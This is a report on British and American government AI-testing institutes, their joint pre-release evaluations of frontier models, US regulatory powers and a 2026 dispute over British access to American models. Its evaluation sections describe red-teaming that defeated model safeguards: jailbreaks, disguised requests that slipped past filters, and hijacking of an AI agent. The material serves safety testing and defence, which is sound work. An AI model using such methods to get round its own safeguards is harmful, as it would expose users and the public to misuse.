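# The UK AI Safety Institute's work with the United States, and the role of state and city regulators in AI governance

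## The institutions and who has power over AI companies

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research body inside the British government. It tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and advises ministers on the dangers it finds. American companies make most of the models it tests. AISI's counterpart in Washington is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Neither body can order a company to hand over a model or delay a release. Congress has passed no general law on frontier models, so the binding American rules on them have come mainly from state legislatures, beginning with California's.

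### The British institute

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023, the same month that Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, held an international AI summit at Bletchley Park. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and narrowed its remit. It would concentrate on serious risks such as cyber-attacks, chemical and biological weapons and criminal misuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In *Our 2025 year in review*, Beaumont (2025), writing as the institute's director, described a mission that had "sharpened and accelerated" over the year. The institute's research is still broader than its new name suggests. Besides cyber misuse, it lists work on whether models could copy themselves without permission, how AI might manipulate people's views, and how to keep control of a system that does not fully share its operators'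 aims.

AISI was a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until July 2026, when Andy Burnham became prime minister and abolished the department on his first day in office. Responsibility for AISI passes to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). Kattel (2026) points out in *The Moving Ministry* that a British prime minister can move or close a department very easily, whereas many continental governments would need years and a change in the law. A prime minister can move or close AISI just as easily, since no statute establishes it.

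The AI Security Institute has large resources for a body of this kind. It puts its funding at £66 million a year and its technical staff at more than 100, and it has priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. DSIT (2026) wrote in its last annual report that the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models and had access agreements covering the major frontier developers. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised an additional £120 million in October, partly for testing new systems and partly for developing technical standards.

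AISI lacks legal power. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee examined the institute's position in November 2026. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), says that AISI "is not a regulator" and that its work depends on companies choosing to cooperate. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release or hear about an incident, and it does not settle what happens when AISI thinks a model is dangerous and the developer disagrees. The committee counted ten gaps in the British framework, including the lack of any statutory power to obtain a model and the lack of any power to halt its deployment. American and Chinese firms also develop most of the leading models outside British jurisdiction. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, also find that AISI lacks legal power.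 They add that the institute relies on the goodwill of the companies and that only legislation could change this.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would raise security standards for essential services and their suppliers. On 19 October 2026 the government tabled an amendment on AI, whose reach is disputed. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a fairly modest purpose of helping the government learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with the detail left to later regulations and consultation. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the clause as a very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Its reach will depend heavily on those later regulations. The bill was not yet law in late November. The Commons was considering amendments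 from the House of Lords on the 24th, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

### The American centre

The UK and US governments both announced plans for AI safety institutes in November 2023, according to *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the UK government's summary of the memorandum under which the two institutes agreed to work together. The US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), as it was then called, was housed in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. NIST develops measurement methods and technical standards, which companies mostly adopt because they find them useful, so it is better suited to measuring AI models than to policing them. In *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), members of Congress cited NIST's "expertise in measurement science" and its reputation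 for impartiality when they asked for more money for the renamed centre.

In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned US AISI into CAISI. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* described the new centre as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". The UK and US governments had removed "safety" from their institutes' names within four months of each other. The American centre kept its testing work. IFP, a Washington think tank, calls it the government's primary hub for understanding advanced AI, with a mandate to develop evaluations and standards, monitor the field, and bring technical expertise into government.

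AISI's annual budget is several times larger than CAISI's. IFP puts CAISI's operating budget at $15 million, while Almeida (2026), in *NIST Secures $55 Million for AI Standards and Safety Research*, reports $10 million for the centre in the 2026 appropriation, out of $55 million for all of NIST's AI work. The Trump administration has not defended the gap. Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science adviser, told a House hearing in January 2026 that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). Even the centre's supporters are unsure how much more it needs. At a committee session in June, the California Republican Jay Obernolte said that nobody could yet know exactly what it needed, according to Roll Call (2026). He proposed lifting a cap on the number of technical experts it could hire, then withdrew the proposal because the right number was unclear.

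That session concerned a bill to give CAISI its first basis in law. MeriTalk notes that the centre survived the change from the Biden to the Trump administration, but with a new name and mission statement, and a Commerce Secretary could change both again. The US House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would establish a centre by amending a 2020 AI statute, and the House science committee advanced the bill in June. A Senate bill would do something similar, and Congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) describes its standards and testing as mostly voluntary. Neither bill had become law by July, when Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argued that a statute would protect the centre from political pressure and make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish. Transformer also observed that the House bill would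 in effect let CAISI continue its current work. Such a statute would secure the centre's existence but give it no power over the companies.

### What an evaluation is, and why timing matters

An evaluation of a frontier model is an experiment to find out what the model can do. Testers begin with a specific worry, such as that a model could break into a company's network for someone with little skill. They then build a task to simulate this, such as a small set of computers, cut off from the internet, with planted weaknesses and a secret file on the last machine. They give the model a goal and the tools a human attacker would use, then check whether it reached the file. They repeat the attempt many times, because the same model may succeed on one try and fail on the next, and compare the results with those of earlier models and human specialists. Realistic trials in biology and chemistry would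 be dangerous, so testers rely more on expert questions and harmless laboratory tasks.

Testers also check whether the developer's safeguards work. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that block some of the answers, and testers try to get round these defences as a determined misuser would. A government wants to measure both capability and safeguards, because a very capable model may be well guarded and a less capable one easily misused. AISI publishes some of its findings. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* drew on two years of tests in areas that included cyber, chemistry and biology, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. AISI also offers Inspect, its software for running evaluations, for free. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that several other national institutes and independent evaluators,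 some of them American, use it.

A good score on such a test is firm evidence that a model has an ability, but a poor score is weaker evidence that it lacks one, since the testers may have given it too little time or the wrong tools. According to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026), AISI warned in a July 2026 research briefing that low-budget tests can underestimate what a model could do for an attacker, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". CAISI's small budget therefore affects the quality of its results as well as their number.

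Testers want access before release, when the developer can still respond to their findings by strengthening a filter, retraining the model or postponing the launch. The owners of vulnerable systems can also start repairs before attackers have the same tool. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-release testing. The developer has fewer options after release, and almost none if the model is open-weight. The numerical parameters that make such a model work are published, so anyone can download and run a copy, and nobody can recall the copies.

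Early testing of closed models, which stay on the developer's own servers, also helps a government anticipate what open models will be able to do. The AI Security Institute found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If that pattern holds, a government that learns of a new hacking ability in an unreleased closed model has perhaps half a year before a model with a similar ability is free to download.

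Developers that give early access show an unreleased product to outsiders, sometimes from a foreign government, and risk an unwelcome result just before a launch. Companies have mostly agreed to do this, but they could stop.

### Who can make rules in the United States

In the United States, power over AI companies is divided between levels of government. Congress may legislate only on subjects that the Constitution assigns to it, but one of these is commerce between the states, and the courts read that power broadly enough to cover a company that sells AI services across the country. Congress could therefore require every frontier developer to submit its models for testing, but it has not done so.

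Federal agencies cannot fill the gap on their own, because an agency has only the powers that a statute gives it. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, can sue a company for deceiving customers about an AI product, under a 1914 law that covers nearly every kind of business. No statute lets any federal agency license frontier models in general. CAISI has even less power, because it has no statute of its own and NIST, which houses it, does not regulate AI.

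Presidents can move faster by executive order, a written instruction to the agencies they direct. A president can use an order to tell CAISI what to study or departments what software to buy. An order can place duties on private companies only where the Constitution or an existing statute gives the president that authority, and the next president can cancel it. President Biden's October 2023 order used a Cold War defence production statute to require developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

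A state legislature needs no grant of power from the federal government and may pass laws on almost anything that affects its residents' health, safety or welfare. This is why states license doctors and drivers and regulate insurance. A state can also bind a company with headquarters elsewhere if the company does business with people in the state. But a state law may not violate constitutional rights such as free speech, discriminate against businesses from other states, or burden trade between states too heavily.

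Each state also has an attorney general, its chief legal officer, whom voters elect in most states. Attorneys general can investigate companies, demand documents and sue for penalties. Legislatures often assign them to enforce new AI laws, but attorneys general can act without a new law because every state already has a general law against deceptive business practices.

A city has only the powers that its state's constitution or legislature gives it. Many states allow their larger cities "home rule", a broad authority over local affairs. New York City has used its authority to regulate hiring software. In most cases, though, the state legislature can override a city's rule.

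### When federal and state law collide

Under the Constitution, valid federal law prevails over state law. Lawyers call this preemption. It is express when Congress explicitly bars states, in a statute, from regulating a matter. It is implied when Congress has not done so but a court finds that the state law conflicts with federal law, or that federal law covers the field so fully that it leaves states no room to regulate.

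Suppose one state requires AI developers to report a serious accident within five days, and Congress later passes a law that allows thirty. If Congress meant its rule as a floor, a minimum that states may exceed, developers in that state must still report within five days. If Congress meant it as a ceiling, which forbids anything stricter, developers in every state have thirty days. If Congress did not make its meaning clear, a developer and the state will probably end up in court. The state could argue that a report on day five satisfies both laws, so the two do not conflict. The developer could answer that Congress chose thirty days to give companies time to investigate properly, and that the state's rule defeats that purpose.

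Preemption must come from federal law, such as a statute or a regulation that an agency makes under one. A president cannot cancel a state's AI law by executive order alone. The state law therefore stays in force unless Congress agrees on a replacement or a court strikes it down.

AISI and CAISI have specialists who can examine an unreleased model, but only if the developer agrees. A state can impose duties on developers without their agreement and fine those that do not comply. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they assess and limit severe risks, and to report critical safety incidents to the state. It does not require them to let anyone test a model.

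## Joint testing by the UK and US institutes, 2024 to 2026

On 1 April 2024, Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, and Gina Raimondo, the US Commerce Secretary, signed a memorandum of understanding that formalised cooperation between the two institutes. Such a memorandum records what the parties intend to do and normally creates no legal duties. Donelan listed its contents two weeks later in a statement published as UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024). The institutes would develop a shared approach to evaluating models, run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, collaborate on technical research, explore staff exchanges, and share information as far as national laws and their contracts allowed.

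These commitments were cautious. Testing a public model did not require any company to hand over an unreleased one, and the governments promised only to explore staff exchanges. UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* was bolder, describing a "landmark agreement" to test advanced models jointly, share access to them and transfer expert staff.

### Which promises they kept

The institutes ran their joint test on a publicly accessible model within eight months. In October and November 2024, US AISI, AISI and Singapore's institute tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on three public benchmarks. Two were old tests of school arithmetic and reading comprehension, and the third measured performance in fourteen languages. The specialists met weekly to coordinate the runs and analyse the results. They knew the two older benchmarks were probably too easy to separate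 good models from very good ones, but NIST explained that they used them because the aim was to learn how several institutes could run one test together.

There is much less evidence that the institutes kept their promise to exchange staff. *Updates on AISI's work*, the UK institute's dated list of posts from February 2024 to October 2026, includes no announcement of an exchange with the American institute. In September 2025 the two governments again named exchanging talent as an aim, which suggests that few exchanges had happened by then, although short secondments may have gone ahead without publicity. AISI announced a San Francisco office in May 2024, but that placed British staff near the companies, not inside the American institute.

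The other three promises, on methods, research and information, had no clear end point. The best evidence on them comes from the tests the institutes ran together.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The institutes jointly tested two models before release, both in late 2024. The first was an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October, and the second was OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. Newer models have since surpassed both, so the scores are now of historical interest, but the tests remain the most fully documented examples of how the two institutes divide work.

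US AISI signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Its director at the time, Elizabeth Kelly, said she looked forward to beginning "technical collaborations" with them, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

The Sonnet test covered biology, cyber attacks, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. The o1 test left out safeguards. Each institute ran its own tests in each area, and US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* calls them "separate but complementary". The two teams had access during the same limited period, worked together on methods and on interpreting the results, and gave the developer their findings before the release.

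Many of the tests treated the model as an agent, a system that works towards a goal in steps. The full Sonnet report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describes the procedure. The testers' software sent the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of everything it had done so far. The model replied with an action, such as a command to run. The software ran the command inside a sealed virtual computer, added the outcome to the record and sent everything back. This repeated until the model succeeded or ran out of steps. Staff first practised on a separate set of tasks so they could correct prompts and tools that were limiting the model's performance, then ran the full set.

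For cyber attacks, US AISI used Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from public hacking competitions in which the model has to find a short string of text hidden in a computer system. UK AISI used 47 challenges of the same kind, 15 of them public and 32 developed privately. The private ones guard against the possibility that a model may have seen public challenges and their solutions during training. UK AISI's reviewers also graded every task by the skill a person would need to solve it. A "technical non-expert" might be a software engineer who knows little about security, while a "cybersecurity apprentice" has worked in the field for one to three years. Both institutes allowed ten attempts at each task and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. This is a sensible measure for hacking because an attacker usually knows when a break-in has worked and needs only one success.

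US AISI tested the models' biology skills with multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. When it gave Sonnet software for analysing sequences, the model did slightly better than human experts on questions about DNA and proteins. It did about as well as them on reading tables, and clearly worse on laboratory protocols, cloning procedures and scientific figures. o1 performed about as well as the best comparison models. UK AISI did not publish its own biology findings for either model.

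To test software and AI development, US AISI asked the models to improve a machine-learning model and scored them from 0% (no improvement) to 100% (the best that humans had achieved). UK AISI used private tasks in software engineering and general reasoning. The institutes compared the upgraded Sonnet with its earlier version and with OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o. They then compared o1 with those three models and the upgraded Sonnet. The table gives the main scores, with the best comparison model's score in brackets.

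| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges (US AISI) | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| Hacking tasks at non-expert level (AISI) | 90% (82%) | 79% (90%) |
| Hacking tasks at apprentice level (AISI) | 36% (29%) | 36% (46%) |
| Improving a machine-learning model (US AISI) | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| Software engineering (AISI) | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| General reasoning (AISI) | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

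The apprentice-level figure for o1 is in doubt. The full o1 report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) gives 46% in its summary but 36% in its detailed results. The shorter overview, US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, also gives 36%.

Most of the differences in the table are small given the number of tasks tested. Sonnet's shortfall of 2.5 points on 40 challenges amounts to one challenge. Its apprentice score of 36% comes from only 14 tasks. The institutes estimated the uncertainty by dividing the standard deviation of the task scores by the square root of the number of tasks. If each task counts as either solved or unsolved, the standard error of Sonnet's apprentice score is about 13 points, nearly twice its lead over the next model. In the second exercise, AISI retested the same upgraded Sonnet on 13 apprentice tasks for comparison with o1, and its score rose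 from 36% to 46%.

The clearest result for o1 was on the American challenges, where it solved every one that any comparison model solved, plus three in cryptography that none of the others did. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency helped US AISI with this part, and specialists from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. The institutes received an early version of o1, which often made mistakes in using tools and formatting its output. They adapted their software to help it recover, but warned that a version better tuned for using tools might score higher on many of the tests.

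US AISI found that publicly known jailbreaks, inputs that trick a model into answering requests it should refuse, got past Sonnet's safeguards in most cases. UK AISI also got past them routinely, using both public and private jailbreaks. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, said the biology and safeguard results raised "alarming questions about the state of AI safety". The institutes drew a narrower conclusion, noting that they had tested one version of the built-in safeguards, that developers have other ways to prevent misuse, and that Britain and the United States may differ on what counts as a harmful request.

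Both full reports warn against treating the results as a sign that a model is safe or suitable for release. The testers had little time and spent far less on running the models than it would have cost to pay people to do the same tasks, so the scores may understate the models' abilities.

### Work on safeguards in 2025

In 2025 the institutes focused more of their joint work on finding weaknesses that developers could fix. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each published an account of this work. AISI's short account, *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, describes the collaboration as voluntary and credits the companies with giving "in-depth model access", including internal tools and details of their safeguards.

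*Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, which Whittaker wrote for the law firm Burges Salmon, summarises the companies' accounts. OpenAI gave AISI versions of its models that do not refuse dangerous requests, and let the testers read the reasoning of the system that monitors conversations for danger. This access, which ordinary customers do not have, lets testers examine each layer of protection separately. Without it, a tester who fails to get a harmful answer cannot easily tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked the answer.

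AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in the protections against biological misuse in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks for users. OpenAI responded by changing the product, how it enforced its policies and how it trained its filters. CAISI, as the American institute was by then called, tested whether an attacker could hijack the agent. It found two previously unknown flaws that, in certain conditions, could let an attacker control a user's session and impersonate the user. About half of its trial attacks succeeded. OpenAI fixed the two flaws within one business day.

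Both institutes also tested successive versions of the filters that Anthropic used with Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They found disguised requests that the filters missed and general methods that defeated the filters across many kinds of request. Anthropic changed the design of the system as well as individual filters.

This testing was more useful than the 2024 tests, at least for the companies' customers, because each finding gave engineers something to fix. It is also the best evidence that the institutes kept their promise to do technical research together. The one-day repair is impressive, though it applied only to the two hijacking flaws. A weakness in a filter may take longer to fix if the developer has to retrain the filter. The public accounts come from the companies and the institutes, which all had reason to present the work as a success, and a list of repaired weaknesses cannot show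 how many others remained.

### Kimi K3

In spring 2026, AISI published evaluations of two new American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, under its own name. Its next published assessment with CAISI covered Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. CAISI had evaluated an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, without AISI.

A government does not need a developer's consent to test an open-weight model, because its evaluators can run a copy on their own machines, where the developer cannot see the test questions or cut off access. The evaluators can also modify the model, for example by training it to stop refusing requests, as a criminal might. They can buy access to a closed model as ordinary customers, but they then face the same safeguards as everyone else and have to send their questions to the developer's servers, and the developer can close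 their account.

The institutes tested Kimi K3 before its weights were public. Moonshot had launched the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The joint assessment, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), appeared on 23 July. It attributes its short list of tests to how Moonshot hosted the model, but does not explain how the evaluators gained access. UK AISI planned to run its usual tests once the weights were public. According to TechInformed, Moonshot later released them under its own licence.

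The institutes published results from two main tests. One, ExploitBench from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known weaknesses in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model at hacking in June 2026. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, running code of the attacker's choice on the target. The strongest models reached that stage in 20 of the 41 cases on average.

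The second test simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network, spread over about 20 machines, that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached between steps 28 and 29. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable models had done so in six and seven out of ten. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to above 40%.

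The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack a small, poorly defended network by itself if someone told it to and gave it initial access. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying. The simulated network was easier to attack than a real one in some respects, because nobody was defending it, setting off an alarm carried no penalty, and its builders had deliberately left a route through.

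They also placed Kimi K3 on a common scale with other models, using a method related to one from educational testing that estimates question difficulty and candidate ability together. On this scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise an even chance to about 91%. Kimi K3's position is less certain than the other models' because it is based only on ExploitBench.

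The comparison still needed American companies to cooperate. The institutes tested closed American models with some safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. Ordinary customers cannot switch those safeguards off. The institutes could have assessed Kimi K3 without an agreement with an American developer, but they would have had a much poorer idea of how far it trailed the leading models.

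### The agreements behind the tests

While this testing went on, the two governments tried to make it part of a much larger agreement. On 18 September 2025, during President Trump's state visit to Britain, they signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, which covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum computing. The White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) says that the deal "strengthens and refocuses" the partnership between CAISI and AISI. In a short clause, the governments ask the institutes to work towards best practice in measurement and standards, improve understanding of the most advanced models, and exchange staff.

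The deal is another memorandum without legal force, and it depends on trade. Under the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal*, it takes effect alongside "substantive progress" on a wider economic agreement from May 2025. The United States suspended the deal in December 2025. Officials cited concerns about Britain's approach to digital regulation and food standards, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US pauses US$40bil technology deal with Britain* (2025). British officials told reporters that Washington wanted concessions in areas of trade outside the partnership, according to Washington Examiner's *US pauses ‘historic’ technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025). Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, demanded "substantial progress" in the trade talks before the deal could resume, in a post quoted in Free Malaysia Today's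 *UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal* (2025).

Talks restarted in February 2026, but progress has been slow. The memorandum called for a working group of ministers within six months of taking effect. When a member of Parliament asked in May about progress on setting it up, the minister replied on 5 June that ministerial discussions were continuing, but did not mention a working group (UK Parliament, *Trade Agreements*, 2026). *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) described the revival as partial in late October, with Britain's tax on large digital companies and its online safety rules still in dispute.

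The institutes kept working together after the deal was suspended. The deal had left existing agreements between the two governments unchanged, so the 2024 memorandum did not depend on it. The Kimi K3 assessment came out while the deal was still suspended.

The institutes' agreements with developers matter more than either memorandum for access to unreleased models. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, the agreements cover research and testing before and after release, and developers may supply models with reduced safeguards or none. MeriTalk reported that CAISI had also renegotiated the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. CAISI's new director, Chris Fall, said that the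 wider agreements would help the centre to "scale our work in the public interest".

AISI announced its own agreement with Microsoft on the same day. According to UK AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety*, it covers dangerous capabilities, safeguards, and research on how conversational systems deal with people in sensitive situations. Microsoft presented the British and American agreements together in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, but each is a separate agreement with a different institute. AISI therefore needs Microsoft's permission to test its models, but not CAISI's. However, an American company may listen to its own government, which in 2026 asked for models to be withheld from the British.

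According to the UK government's summary of the 2024 memorandum, the two countries would also develop similar partnerships elsewhere and work with other governments on testing standards. An international network of AI safety institutes followed in November 2024, and the Llama exercise was its pilot. The network's members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In July 2025 AISI reported a further joint exercise, on agents, which covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber attacks.

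In December 2025, the same month that Washington suspended the technology deal, CAISI hosted a meeting of the network in San Diego. The network dropped "safety" from its name there, as its British and American members had done earlier that year, and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. CAISI (2026) later said it would "advocate for U.S. interests" within the network, as well as for good measurement.

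The members met again in Seoul in July 2026, as they completed their first guidance document, NAAIMES's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science Best Practice* (2026). It covers automated tests of language models and complements guidance from NIST. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the guidance's subjects, which include choosing a test that fits the question, keeping results comparable, drawing out what a model can really do, and keeping proper logs. The members plan to address agents next. The guidance is voluntary, but evaluators who follow it should find it easier to compare their results, so it is probably the fullest response so far to the 2024 promise of shared methods.

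### What joint testing adds

The 2024 tests were joint in a limited sense. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) put "joint" in quotation marks and described the Sonnet exercise as parallel testing. That seems fair, since each institute chose its own tasks and published its own scores, and they could have done most of this without coordinating.

The second set of tests was still useful, because it showed that the models' ranking depended heavily on the choice of tasks. The upgraded Sonnet did slightly worse than the best comparison model on the American hacking challenges but slightly better on AISI's apprentice tasks. o1 had a clear lead on the American challenges but trailed on the British tasks. A government that had seen only one set of results might have drawn too firm a conclusion about either model.

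Two uncoordinated tests would have revealed that as well, but coordination helped in other ways. The institutes tested the same pre-release version during the same period and built their agents to a common basic design, which removed some reasons for their results to differ. For the o1 test, US AISI also rebuilt its version of Cybench on Inspect, AISI's free evaluation software. Each team could question the other's reading of the results before the developer saw them. The institutes could also specialise, as they did in 2025, when AISI worked on biological safeguards at OpenAI and CAISI on agent hijacking. Specialising matters particularly for CAISI because its budget is much smaller.

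Because the institutes ran different tasks on Sonnet, they could not check whether two competent teams would get the same score from the same model. A disagreement might have exposed a fault in one team's set-up. They did run identical benchmarks on Llama, but those were too easy to reveal much about dangerous abilities. The Kimi K3 assessment gives a single set of results under both institutes' names, so readers cannot tell whether one team checked the other's work.

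Joint work also limits openness. The 2024 memorandum allows the institutes to share information only as national law and their contracts permit, and the public sees less than the institutes do. AISI reasonably decided not to publish its biology results, since details of such tests could help someone misuse a model. Canada's institute makes a similar case for "selective disclosure" in a paper for the network. But outsiders have to take part of the result on trust and cannot see whether the British and American biology findings agreed.

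A more basic objection is that nobody has to act on the results of voluntary tests. In 2024 both institutes told Anthropic what they had found, including how easily they got past Sonnet's safeguards, and Anthropic released the model on 22 October. The institutes published their results four weeks later. They had no power to delay the release, and they said the tests were not meant to show whether the model was fit to be released.

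AISI comes closest to a reply in its account of the 2025 work, where it says the testing is meant to help governments understand the risks and help developers strengthen their systems. Neither purpose requires a power to stop a release. AISI also says its evaluations benefited from the companies' internal tools and details of their safeguards. A developer that feared punishment might hand over only what the law required. The repairs at OpenAI and Anthropic support this argument, because the testers found faults the companies had missed and the companies fixed them.

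The reply works best where a company and an institute want the same thing. OpenAI had an obvious commercial reason to fix a flaw that let strangers take over its customers' sessions. If an institute advised a delay of several months, or the withdrawal of a profitable feature, its advice would conflict with the company's interests. None of the joint tests published so far records such a disagreement, so they don't show how a company would respond.

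## The 2026 dispute over British access to American models

AISI can test an unreleased American model only if the developer agrees to share it and the US government does not object. In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models, and in September it asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to give new models to AISI until American officials had tested them. It reportedly dropped the September request in October, after lobbying by a British minister.

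### The June ban

On 12 June 2026 Anthropic announced that foreign nationals, including its own overseas staff, could no longer use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, two versions of its most capable model. The US Commerce Department had ordered the ban. According to Ingham (2026), in *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump*, Anthropic said the government believed there was a way round Fable 5's safeguards. The company had received only verbal evidence of this. The supposed workaround was narrow and consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Such a request can be innocent or dangerous, since repairing a flaw and exploiting it both require finding it first.

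Anthropic obeyed the order but argued that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases. It could not quickly build a system for checking users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from all users worldwide, including Americans.

Keir Starmer, then prime minister, had officials spend the weekend asking the White House to exempt Britain. *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026) reports that a single unnamed source close to President Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance". Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, complained on the record that another country's decision had cut Britain off from the world's most advanced AI, and said Britain needed "sovereign AI capability".

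The ban was temporary, but the administration kept intervening in who could use new models. It asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in a memo that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases. By mid-July the administration was dictating which companies could have new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026). In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished in September, so the public could not check whether it had rules about foreign testers.

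### Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5.1 keeps its full abilities in cyber security and biology, and Anthropic limits who can use it (AWS, 2026). Any customer could buy access to Fable 5.1. Mythos 5.1 is the more informative version for a government tester.

Anthropic did not give Mythos 5.1 to AISI. The Financial Times broke the story, and *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) describes it as the first time the company had bypassed the institute before a release. Anthropic said in its announcement that the model was "only available to a set of US organisations", and that the company was working with the US government to extend access to other domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. This suggests that the government had a say in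 which partners got access next, but the announcement does not state that the government had told Anthropic to leave AISI out.

British officials were restrained in public. The Cabinet Office said that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic", which fits either account of what had happened. Henry de Zoete, by then the institute's director, acknowledged that it did not have access to Anthropic's model. Because he confirmed this, the withholding of Mythos 5.1 is the best-established event in the dispute.

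Suspicion first fell on the companies. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reported fears of a "protectionist" trend among American developers. OpenAI's behaviour that week did not fit this explanation well. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most advanced model, the week of its release, even though OpenAI rated the model's cyber abilities as "critical".

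### The September request

On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. President Trump and Andy Burnham, who had replaced Starmer in July, met at the United Nations in New York the same day. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security.

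A senior administration official gave Politico two reasons: the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared them with partners, and it wanted the first review "because they're American companies". The official added that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

Nobody involved confirmed the request under their own name. Politico relied on that official and one other person familiar with the matter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). On 25 September a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). Neither company would comment, and the White House did not respond to reporters. Since people in both governments gave the same account, the request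 very probably happened. Its exact terms are much less certain, including which models it covered, how long the American review would take and what would happen to a company that refused.

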